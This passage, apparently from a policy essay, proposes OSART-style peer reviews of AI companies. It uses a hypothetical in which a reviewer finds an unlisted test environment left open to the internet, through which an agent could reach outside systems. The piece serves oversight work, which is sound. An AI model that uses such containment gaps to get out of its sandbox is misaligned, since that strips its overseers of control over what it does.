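A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer could learn without seeing trade secrets. Suppose she asks for the register of test environments where agents may run code. It lists 40, but she and a company engineer find 43. One of the three unlisted environments has an internet connection that someone opened for an afternoon's work in March and never closed. The engineer confirms these facts. The reviewer can now report that the company does not keep effective control of its test environments, and explain that an agent could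 reach outside systems. She has not seen the model's weights, architecture or training methods.

She had no international standard to cite, so she could rely on the company's own policy if it covered test environments, and otherwise only on her professional judgment.

The visit would not establish whether the model is safe, just as an OSART mission does not certify a reactor. The team would not see weights, training methods or customer data. If it included experts from a rival state, the host would probably also exclude its defences against theft, and would want to close the open connection before they arrived. Emergency drills and lessons from past incidents would be easier subjects for a first exchange between American and Chinese companies, because they expose fewer secrets and the two governments have already agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

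The nuclear programmes also suggest terms that an AI company should settle before reviewers visit. Many OSART missions had no follow-up, so the company should agree at the start to a return visit within months. Before it knows the findings, it should commit to publishing them. Amano wanted the IAEA to choose reactors at random. Similarly, a company could let reviewers choose at random which incident records and test environments to examine.
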